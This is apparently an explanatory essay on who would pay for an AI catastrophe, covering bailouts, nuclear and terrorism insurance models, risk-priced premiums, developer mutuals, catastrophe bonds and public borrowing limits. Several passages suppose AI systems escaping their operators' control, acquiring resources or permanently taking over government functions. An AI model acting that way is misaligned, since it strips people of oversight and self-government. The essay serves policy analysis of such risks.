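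Sacks, then still at the White House, replied the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things badly wrong. OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years at the time.

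Altman also had to explain an earlier interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, in which he had said the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He said he had meant a catastrophe, such as an attacker using AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, not a company that had built too many data centers. He also said he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. OpenAI withdrew its request for help with financing, but Altman still expected the state to deal with the worst disasters.

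Sacks's argument about competition applies only to a failed developer's customers, who can switch to another company. If a developer's system had helped someone poison a city's water, having four other developers still in business would not help the people who drank it. Refusing bailouts fits well with relying on liability, because both make investors bear the cost of their company's mistakes, but neither gives victims anything once the company and its insurers have run out of money.

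The government could rescue an AI company with the methods it used in 2008. The company's lenders and suppliers would be owed money, and its data centers would still work. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, which is about 3 percent of a year's US output and less than half the median fiscal cost of a banking crisis in a high-income country. A rescue would probably cost much less, because suppliers could find other customers for some of the computers.

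The main obstacles are legal and political. Since 2010 the law has barred the Federal Reserve from lending to a single failing company as it did to AIG, so a large rescue would probably need a vote in Congress. But the government can support a company it values in other ways. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paid for mostly with grants it had already awarded the company. Trout points out that favorable loans and contracts after a disaster would also amount to subsidies, even if nobody called them a bailout.

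Opponents of bailouts, such as Sherer in the Open Markets Institute report, want the government to prepare to refuse a bailout. If lenders believed a promise to refuse, they would charge risky developers more or lend them less, which would make a collapse less damaging. As with banks, though, the government might break its promise in a crisis.

A government's promise not to rescue failing companies should be easier to keep for AI companies than for banks. An AI company's failure would not start a run on its competitors, because they have no depositors, and a bankruptcy court can keep its data centers operating while looking for a buyer. The promise would be harder to keep if banks and insurers had lent the industry so much that its failure threatened them too, or if hospitals and the armed forces could not function without one company's models.

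A bailout would not necessarily help the people the company's system had harmed. If the government lent a developer $50 billion and the company spent it on its computing contracts, the victims would get nothing. The government could instead make compensation a condition of the loan, or wipe out the shareholders and use the company's future profits to pay claims. It could also let the company fail and compensate the victims directly. For the small uninsured developer, Congress would then have to decide how much of the remaining $95 billion to pay.

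## What public backstops have been proposed for AI?

Congress could decide who would pay for an AI catastrophe before one happens. Most proposals copy one of two American programs, which cover nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. Trout's 2024 proposal would instead charge developers for risks before any harm occurs, so it could discourage even those risks that could cause more damage than anyone could pay for.

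### What the nuclear law promises

In the 1950s, electricity companies did not want to build nuclear reactors because an accident might bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover for a severe one. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability and makes sure it can pay up to that limit.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for nuclear accidents. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor. This provides up to another $15 billion, although many descriptions still give an older figure of about $13 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total for both layers to $16.3 billion.

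Owners pay the $15 billion only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

In return for the limit, victims of a severe radiation release do not have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the radiation caused their injury or damage and what it cost them. The system paid quickly after the one serious American accident so far, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no accident has reached the second layer.

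In 1957 the government was a third layer of cover for reactor accidents, and people often still describe it that way. Reactor owners had $60 million of insurance, and the government had a legal duty to cover the next $500 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the NRC, explains how that duty disappeared. A 1975 amendment made reactor owners share the cost of accidents, at first up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, those payments could total $400 million, and the insurance had grown to $160 million. Together they matched the old limit of $560 million, so the government's share fell to zero.

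The law provides only a procedure for damage above today's limit. If a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president sends Congress an estimate of the damage and proposals for paying. Congress has set itself the goal of "full and prompt compensation", but the act names no source of money, and one Congress cannot force a later one to approve any. In the final draft of their report, Arceneaux and colleagues call the arrangement "not an indemnity nor a government guarantee". The NRC tells the public only that Congress is committed to determining whether more relief is required. Congress could therefore fulfill its commitment by reviewing the accident and paying very little.

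The government still has a duty to pay in some parts of the nuclear industry. It indemnifies small reactors for up to $500 million. It also covers the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites for up to $16.6 billion per accident, and can fine most of them for breaking safety rules.

An accident at a large reactor could easily exceed the limit. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of the costs outside the plant from a worst-case accident, which ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the limit for a three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

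Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Another weakness is that careful and careless owners pay the same share per reactor. Trout similarly criticizes the fees the government charged for its indemnity. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

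### The same layers for AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that ordinary insurers pay the first losses from an AI catastrophe. An insurer owned by AI developers and bonds sold to investors would cover the next layers, and the government would cover any losses beyond those. The paper sketches these layers as a tower, with proportions that are only illustrative. Its 37 authors come from insurers, universities and AI companies, and not all of them endorse every claim in it.

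Trout and colleagues want a government layer partly to stop insurers from withdrawing cover after a disaster. They put the cost of the September 11, 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for deaths and destroyed property. Most of the rest came from frightened people changing their behavior. Insurers made matters worse by withdrawing terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and stopped building projects whose lenders required that cover. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers reacted the same way.

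A government promise to cover the largest losses could keep insurers in the market, much as a guarantee keeps depositors in a bank. The promise could prevent some of the trillions in lost output, but none of the original $100 billion loss. In exchange, the government could require developers to improve security, be more open and pay a premium. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, since no private company could produce those results.

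Trout and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as their precedent and describe its third layer as the government's. But an AI law that copied the current act would not promise insurers that the government would pay. To reassure them, Congress would have to commit to paying, as it did in 1957.

The second layer would also be harder to fund for AI than for nuclear power, because there are 95 reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers would have to pay about $3 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15 billion, or $20 billion each to raise $100 billion. Alphabet could probably afford $20 billion, but a startup could not. An AI catastrophe could also cut every developer's income at once, whereas most reactors can keep selling electricity after an accident at another reactor.

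A shared layer of coverage can raise only as much as its members can pay, and asking for too much could bankrupt the weakest of them. Reactor owners already face a version of this problem. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the owners they studied could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor, and that smaller companies might fail to pay if Congress asked for more.

Copying the nuclear scheme, with its limit on liability, would help some victims and hurt others. In the earlier example, an AI agent does $100 billion of damage to electricity networks. If the developer had $5 billion in assets and no insurance payout, victims would recover $5 billion under present law and $16.3 billion under a copy of the nuclear scheme. But if the developer were liable for all the damage and could pay for it, the limit would cut victims' recovery to $16.3 billion unless Congress added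 more. That developer would also have less reason to prevent the accident. Congress could avoid these problems by copying the shared layer without the limit, though developers would then face larger bills than reactor owners do.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes dividing losses differently. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, and an industry pool would pay for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe. The federal government would reinsure the extreme losses, meaning it would insure the insurers. The nuclear industry's pool instead covers rare accidents that exceed a site's insurance. Developers could build up Stetler's pool from regular contributions, but the government would have to cover a larger share of a catastrophe's losses than it would with a nuclear-style pool.

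Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also models its scheme on Price-Anderson, but for AI in fields such as health care and transportation. Its examples include self-driving cars and software that hospitals use to manage risk. Accidents with these products would probably be smaller and more frequent than reactor accidents. Insurers would therefore have more claims to base prices on, which weakens the case for a permanent government role. The scheme would still help victims while insurers collected that data.

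Even the bottom layer, private insurance, is small for now. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than a single nuclear site has, and specialized AI policies go up to about $50 million per customer. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making liability insurance compulsory, as nearly every American state does for cars. Car insurers fund safety ratings because they pay for crashes, and an insurer that had to pay for an AI developer's accidents would have a similar reason to inspect the developer's work.

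### Terrorism reinsurance

Congress created the federal terrorism reinsurance program in 2002, after insurers had withdrawn much of their terrorism cover. The program requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses. In return, it commits the Treasury to share their losses from any attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, once the industry's insured losses pass $200 million.

Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury then pays 80 percent of its remaining losses. Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in those premiums last year and now has $700 million in claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all, and the Treasury pays the other $400 million. Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor an insurer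 that has met its deductible has to pay any more. The 2019 extension of the program runs until December 31, 2027.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this federal cover. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The Treasury must recover some of its payments, plus 40 percent, through a surcharge on business insurance, although recovery is mostly optional after the largest attacks. The surcharge reduces the cost to taxpayers, but it falls on policyholders generally, so it gives individual insurers little reason to price the risk carefully. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, builds up a fund from insurers' premiums, and the UK Treasury lends to it if the fund runs out.

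The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program might already pay for some disasters in which attackers used AI, because it covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. But many business policies exclude biological and chemical harm whatever its cause, and the law lets insurers apply those exclusions to terrorism losses. Harm from an AI system that escaped its operators' control would not count as terrorism unless a person had used the system to carry out an attack.

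In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended a federal backstop for AI in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by Gregory Allen. Allen considers the terrorism program but prefers the layers of Price-Anderson, because they make the industry risk its own money first. He wants Congress to prepare the backstop now and introduce it in stages. The government would first collect reports of AI incidents, because it needs them to set the layers and premiums sensibly. State insurance regulators would also identify which losses businesses can no longer insure.

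Allen suggests about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and a federal layer with no stated limit. He attributes the two private figures to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but the only such figures in its chapter on catastrophes describe the nuclear scheme. Allen's figures are better read as an analogy to that scheme than as an estimate of what AI developers could pay.

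The plan would also need a precise definition of an AI catastrophe. Allen cites the dispute over NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that damaged the drug company Merck's computers. Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, and they did not settle the roughly $1.4 billion dispute until January 2024. To prevent this, Allen wants the law to define which AI model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. A definition based on failures could still exclude mass-casualty misuse, which can happen without a malfunction.

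Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, doubt that AI needs such a backstop. They expect a private market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks, and point out that existing policies pay some AI claims. Allen replies that if they are right, nobody will draw on the backstop and it will cost nothing. That is true of payouts, but the promise could create moral hazard from the day Congress made it, so the premium would need to start then too.

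### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout's 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, uses a premium as its main tool. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay the premium for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for the disasters included in the program. The premium would rise with the amount of computing in the run, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it.

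A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do and how likely it is. For the likelihood, the agency would survey independent experts, insurers, officials and developers, perhaps once a year. A developer that had skipped the latest survey could not start a large training run.

Suppose the agency puts the harm from a disaster at $1 trillion and the survey puts the chance that a training run will cause it at 1 in 10,000. The fee is the harm multiplied by the probability:

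$1 trillion × 1/10,000 = $100 million

Suppose the developer could halve the risk by spending $30 million on safety. If the survey reflects the improvement, the fee falls to $50 million and the developer comes out $20 million ahead. Liability alone would not justify the spending. A company with $20 billion to lose faces an expected loss of only $2 million from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a ruinous lawsuit, so halving that chance saves it $1 million.

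The fee would create the same incentive even if the disaster left nobody to pay or receive compensation, because the developer pays it before training begins and still saves $50 million by making the run safer. If the fee exceeded the developer's expected profit, the developer would not train the model. Trout accepts that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either, but in that case the fee works as a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for the harm its activity does to others.

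Trout offers this as an alternative to law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that could have become an uninsurable catastrophe. Weil's proposal would also make developers pay for disasters that have not happened. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely the smaller harm was related to the larger one, and that developers might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. Such damages may also violate the constitutional right to due process. But they would need no new agency, and courts would at least have an actual accident to examine.

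### Can the survey be trusted?

Developers have a reason to say that their models are safe. The program would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, to set how much it pays people for their answers. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and gives some credit for accurate predictions.

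For example, a survey might ask 100 experts whether the chance of disaster from a training run is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The group predicts that 20 people will choose the higher figure and 80 the lower, but 30 choose the higher and 70 the lower. The main part of each expert's score is the logarithm of the actual share who chose the same answer divided by the predicted share. The 30 who chose the higher figure therefore score log(30/20), or about 0.41, and the other 70 score log(70/80), or about −0.13.

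Respondents have a reason to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so will expect the honest answer to score best. This works only if respondents expect most others to be honest. Trout would therefore make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers, fine people who agreed on their answers in advance, and reward anyone who reported such agreements.

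The example also shows that defensible ways of combining the answers can produce fees that differ by a factor of ten. For a $1 trillion disaster, the fee is $100 million if the agency uses the majority's answer, $370 million if it averages all the answers, and $1 billion if it uses the answer with the highest score.

A developer could still gain by lying. If the fee followed the average, one developer that switched its answer from the higher risk to the lower would save $9 million, so the reward for honesty would have to exceed that. Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. This removes the reason to understate the risk, but it also discards the opinion of the people who know that model best. It may also encourage developers to exaggerate the danger of training runs like their rivals'.

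Experiments suggest that the method can make people more honest. In a study that Trout cites, Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized from a list in which a third of the items were invented. People whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items. The researchers knew which items were invented, but nobody knows the true chance of an AI disaster. Honest experts may all be wrong about it, and after years without a disaster they still could not tell whether the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

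Expert opinion on AI also varies widely. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has put it above 50 percent. These estimates concern AI as a whole, not a single training run. If experts disagreed as much about a single run, a fee based on Hinton's estimate would be more than ten times one based on the median. The agency's estimate of the harm could be just as uncertain, particularly if it had to put a price on human extinction.

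The survey therefore deserves little trust as a measure of risk. It could still be useful if it reliably showed which models or safeguards were safer than others, because developers respond to differences in the fee. But Trout's sample question covers only models trained with a given amount of computing, so two developers with training runs of the same size would pay the same fee even if one were more careful. Trout found the same flaw in the nuclear fees. To avoid it, the survey would also have to cover particular safeguards.

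Trout would keep the fee scale fixed between surveys and charge developers before training. A developer that discovered a danger halfway through a run, or released the model carelessly afterward, would already have paid. It would also have less to fear from a lawsuit than it does today, because the government would cover its liability. The scheme could therefore make developers more careful before a run but less careful once it began, unless the government could also fine them or withdraw their cover.

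### What happens to the fees

Trout would use some of the fees to pay for safety research, because a discovery by one developer can help all of them and each would rather let another pay for it. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money through a formula called quadratic financing, which adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If three developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1)², or $9 million, of which the government provides $6 million. If one developer gives $3 million alone, the project receives only $3 million.

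The formula favors research that several developers want, though a developer could cheat by dividing its contribution among companies it secretly controls. Developers might also agree to support each other's projects just to attract public money. Trout says the government would need defenses against both problems.

The fees could discourage a disaster much more easily than they could cover its losses. Fees spent on research cannot compensate victims, so after a disaster the government would have to fund most of its indemnity through taxes or borrowing. The public would bear the loss even though developers had paid for the risk. Even if the government saved every fee, it would need 10,000 fees of $100 million to cover a $1 trillion disaster.

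### Making other companies and investors pay

Several proposals would raise more private money before taxpayers had to pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry cover damages that a developer could not. Friedman bases this on the guaranty associations that American states require insurers to join. If an insurer fails, the surviving members pay its customers' claims, usually up to a limit.

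Each AI company's share would depend on its risk, as judged by a formula that included its computing, model size and revenue. In the earlier example, the small developer left $75 billion unpaid even with the most insurance available. If a rival's share under the formula were 40 percent, it would owe $30 billion. That prospect would give the rival a strong reason to check the small developer's safety practices and share its own safety tools.

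Friedman's plan could also create moral hazard. He would therefore usually require the developer at fault to use up its own money first, so that it had as much to lose as it does now. But he considers exceptions, since a bankrupt company's staff and technology might end up with a less careful owner. Each exception would resemble a bailout with the industry's money. The plan also does nothing for victims unless the courts hold the developer at fault liable. If the other developers could not pay their bill, one company's failure might cause theirs, as can happen with banks.

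*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for frontier AI developers. It would collect money before an accident, enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. Owners of nuclear plants already have a mutual of this kind for damage to their own sites. Benjamin Franklin helped found America's first successful fire mutual in 1752, and in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit it with encouraging Philadelphians to build in brick.

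Trout doubts that developers would form a strong mutual insurer without a law requiring them to insure against catastrophes. The law would have to stop each company from setting up its own insurer, which would leave the risk with that company. A mutual with five members would still have little money at first. If each paid in $1 billion a year, it would take twenty years to collect $100 billion, before investment returns and claims. Its inspections might be more valuable than its payouts if members were willing to punish one another. Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for the same AI insurance company, which could gain business from such a law.

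In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds for AI, like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors interest each year, and if a defined disaster occurs, some or all of their money goes to pay for the damage. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims' compensation would not depend on the developer's survival.

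Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year and would want another 8 to 12 percent for taking such an uncertain risk. Developers would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered each year. At that rate, five developers spending $10 million each could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. An independent safety rating would raise or lower each company's payments.

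A disaster that triggered the bonds would probably also hit technology shares, so investors would demand more interest for the risk of losing money when they could least afford it. The contract would also have to define the trigger. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. An automatic trigger, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources, would be fast but might pay out in the wrong cases. Trout and colleagues add that developers know much more about their systems than investors do, and that similar bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover for cyberattacks.

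Reti and Weil believe that their safety rating would make even extinction less likely. It might, but the price of the bonds would not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors have no reason to demand more interest for a disaster that would leave nobody alive to spend it. Someone would have to build that risk into the rating deliberately, which raises the same estimation problem as Trout's survey.

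### The largest loss each scheme could cover

| Scheme | Who would pay | Most it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson, existing nuclear law | Insurers and reactor owners | $16.3 billion for an accident at one large reactor |
| Terrorism reinsurance, existing law | Insurers and the Treasury | $100 billion of insured losses a year |
| CSIS plan | Insurers, developers, then the government | Low tens of billions from private layers, with no stated limit on the federal layer |
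| Trout's indemnity | The government | No stated limit |
| Friedman's shared liability | Other developers | Whatever they can afford |
| Developers' mutual | Its members | Whatever they have paid in or can add |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $0.35 to $0.5 billion at first, perhaps $3 to $5 billion later |

Terrorism reinsurance has the highest fixed limit, but it pays only for losses that someone has insured. In a disaster with $100 billion of damage and $30 billion of insurance claims, it would leave $70 billion uncovered. The private AI schemes could be combined, for example by adding $5 billion from bonds to the roughly $20 billion of cover that a developer might be able to buy from commercial insurers. The developer, its rivals, the government or the victims would still bear three quarters of a $100 billion loss.

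## Which losses from an AI catastrophe could public money absorb?

Public money could pay for much larger losses than any private scheme proposed for AI. The US government collects $100 billion, the size of the loss in the earlier examples, in about a week. It collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*, puts the deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion.

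It is harder to judge how much more the government could borrow. Its total debt has passed $40 trillion. *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, as saying that the part held by the public now exceeds the size of the economy. Investors still lend to the government, but it would enter a catastrophe with far more debt than it had before the pandemic.

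Whether public money can absorb a loss depends on more than its size. Bank losses suit a public backstop because the victims have lost money, much of the loss comes from fear or is matched by someone else's gain, the economy can still pay, and the state is not part of what failed. The table applies these conditions to four AI catastrophes.

| Catastrophe | Can money restore what victims lost? | Could a promise to pay prevent much of the loss? | Could the economy still pay? | Could the rescuer still act? |
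|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage of cloud services or a power grid | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, if its own systems work |
| Attack that kills thousands | Income and property, not lives | Some of the economic damage afterward | Yes | Yes |
| Attack that kills millions | Income and property, not lives | A little | Probably, at great cost | Probably |
| Permanent loss of control | No | No | No | No |

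### A long outage

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modeled a cyberattack on a major payments system (Lloyd's, 2023). A failure of cloud services or a power grid would unfold differently but do similar harm, mainly by stopping businesses from earning. Averaged over three levels of severity, the cyberattack would cost the world $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of that, or $220 billion a year, about 0.7 percent of its current output.

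Insurers would cover only a small part of the loss. Lloyd's put the expected loss from this one scenario (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) at $140 billion over five years, or $28 billion a year. Worldwide premiums for all cyber insurance had totalled just over $9 billion in the previous year.

The federal government could pay the rest much as it did in 2020, with grants to businesses and benefits for workers. If it borrowed the whole $1.1 trillion at 3 percent above inflation and repaid it over thirty years, each annual payment would be about $56 billion, or 1 percent of its current revenue. The $1.1 trillion is 3.4 percent of GDP, about half the median fiscal cost of a banking crisis in a high-income country.

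A guarantee could also prevent some of the loss. Suppliers might stop shipping goods because they did not know whether customers could pay. If the government guaranteed payments stuck in the system, trade could continue, and the guarantee would cost little as long as the records survived.

Public money could not bring back any patients who died when a hospital lost power, or recover the goods the country had failed to produce. It also cannot always speed up repairs. A large power transformer can take two years or more to build and deliver, so if an attack destroyed many of them, the affected regions would be short of electricity however much aid they received. If the attack had also disabled the computers and banks that the government needs to send aid, the government would have to use cash and paper checks.

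In the most extreme version, the world loses $16 trillion. Lloyd's gave this a 0.12 percent chance over five years. If the American share stayed the same, the United States would lose about $5 trillion, which is nearly a year of federal revenue and about as much as the government spent on pandemic relief. The government could probably borrow that much again, although inflation might once more pass part of the cost to savers.

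### An attack that kills thousands

In a scenario from *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a terrorist makes a nerve agent with an AI system's help and spreads it on New York subway trains. By the time the subway closes, 5,000 people have ridden in the contaminated cars. Suppose all of them die.

The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks paid families an average of about $2 million for each death. At that rate, the families of the subway victims would receive $10 billion, which the government collects in less than a day. The government could also pay for medical care and cleaning the trains. The families could not count on money from the terrorist, the developer or business insurers.

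Awards from the September 11 fund ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million per death, largely because the fund tried to replace the income each victim would have earned. Money can replace income well enough to keep a family in its home and put the children through college, but the family has still lost a parent.

Public money could cover the losses even from an attack that did far more physical damage. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites a modeled attack on nuclear power plants that caused losses of more than $240 billion. The federal terrorism insurance program stops paying at $100 billion of insured losses, so Congress would have to decide who should bear the other $140 billion, about 0.4 percent of GDP.

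A promise to share future losses could keep insurers in the market, but it would do less for commuters who were afraid to take the train, because they would be worried about dying.

### An attack that kills millions

An engineered virus that killed 1 percent of Americans would kill about 3.4 million people. For comparison, Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and reduced economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP.

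Lloyd's (2024) estimated that a future pandemic would cost the world $13.6 trillion in output over five years, not counting the value of the lives lost. Its estimates ranged from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1 to 6.4 percent of world output. If American output fell by the same percentages for five years, the country would lose between $1.8 trillion and $10.2 trillion.

Compensating bereaved families at the September 11 average would cost another $6.8 trillion. In the worst case, the government would need about $17 trillion to pay for both, more than half of a year's output. On the same thirty-year terms, it would owe about $870 billion a year, on top of the $1.36 trillion it already spends servicing its debt. Together these payments would take about 41 percent of its current revenue. Countries have carried similar burdens after major wars, but lenders would have to believe that this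 country could too, and those lenders would be recovering from the same pandemic.

The government would probably not try to pay so much. It did not generally compensate families for Covid deaths, although it reimbursed up to $9,000 in funeral costs per death. It spent far more on replacing lost incomes, and in fiscal 2021 its deficit reached $2.77 trillion. Those payments shared out what the country was still producing but could not replace the lost output, and in a worldwide pandemic few countries would have spare goods to sell.

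These sums understate how hard it would be to recover from a virus that killed 10 percent of the population. Hospitals, power companies and tax offices would lose workers at the same time, while many others stayed home out of fear. The government might still print money and issue bonds, but there would be much less to buy.

### What the $34 trillion measures

None of these sums puts a value on the lives themselves. Jones does so with the value of a statistical life, about $10 million. For a person facing a 1 percent risk of death, the calculation is:

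1% × $10 million = $100,000

At $100,000 per person, avoiding the risk would be worth $34 trillion to about 340 million Americans. That is slightly more than the country produces in a year and equals 6.3 years of federal revenue. Jones explains that avoiding the risk can be worth more than a year's income because the risk threatens the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more.

The $34 trillion measures what people would give up beforehand to avoid the risk, not a bill that anyone could pay afterward. If the government somehow raised that much after 3.4 million deaths, it could not compensate the people whose lives the figure values, and it would have to collect most of the money from the same survivors it was paying.

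The calculation also gives the same answer for two very different cases. In one, 1 percent of Americans die for certain. In the other, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them die and a 99 percent chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 3.4 million in both, so both come to $34 trillion. In the first case, a damaged country could still care for orphans and rebuild, but if everyone died, there would be no country left to do either.

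Valuing each life at $10 million may overstate what people would pay to avoid a large risk, because the figure comes from choices about much smaller risks. In an earlier study, Jones and two colleagues assumed that Covid would kill 0.44 percent of the population and found that society would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid those deaths. Multiplying the deaths by $10 million gives about 52 percent. The study's figure is lower partly because most of the likely victims were old and had fewer years left.

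Jones uses the value of life to work out how much to spend on prevention. If s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk of extinction from AI, the best choice satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

For a cautious estimate, he assumes that spending 1 percent more cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, an effectiveness of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1 percent and the value of a life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8 percent, or roughly $570 billion a year today.

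When Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. But in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody can yet measure.

### Permanent loss of control

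A permanent loss of control could mean that everyone dies, or that people live on under AI systems they can no longer stop or overrule. If everyone dies, no one is left to pay or receive compensation. If people survive, it is less clear whether public money could absorb the losses, because they might still have jobs, money and a government, at least in name.

Suppose that in such a world people had 10 percent less to live on each year, forever. Borrowing would not help, since no better years would come in which to repay. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, and economists discounted future losses at 3 percent, the total loss would be:

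10% × $32 trillion / (3% − 2%) = $320 trillion

That is ten years of output. Spreading the loss over all taxpayers would change nothing, because every taxpayer would already have suffered it.

People might also become richer, since the systems could run the economy well and give everyone a generous income. But people would have lost the power to change how they lived together through elections, courts or protest. Some might accept that exchange, but the rest would have no way to refuse it, and no payment could give them that power back.

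A government in this position could not act as an independent rescuer, because it collects taxes, pays benefits and gives orders through computers that the AI systems might control. In 1933 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could turn to the government for help, but after a worldwide loss of control over AI there might be no institution left that could help.

### Asking insurers to estimate disasters

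Governments could plan better for the losses they can afford if they knew how large those losses might be. Insurers normally estimate future claims from past ones, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose that the US government describe hypothetical AI disasters to insurers and require them to work out the costs.

They would copy an exercise that the Treasury already runs for terrorism. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, and since at least 2020 it has included a new hypothetical attack each time. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centers in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer estimates its total losses, how far they would exceed its deductible, and how much the government would pay.

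All but the smallest insurers in the market must take part, and at least 90 percent respond. By one estimate, more than 700 responded in 2017, whereas a 2023 disaster exercise at Lloyd's drew on 57 firms. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. It seems likely to continue, since both houses of Congress have passed seven-year extensions. However, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the two houses still disagree about key thresholds.

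Modeling a catastrophe's losses can reveal gaps in a backstop before anyone needs it. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports that a modeled attack on Virginia data centers caused $14.6 billion in insured losses. About 88 percent of those losses, nearly $13 billion, fell into a category of cover that the terrorism program was not designed to handle.

Insurers count only what they would owe, though, which can be far less than what a country would lose. The American loss in the Lloyd's payments scenario is about 75 times the $14.6 billion, partly because the attacks differ and partly because Lloyd's counted lost output whether or not it was insured. A government would have to add its own estimates of deaths and uninsured losses to insurers' figures, or it could badly underestimate the help its citizens would need.

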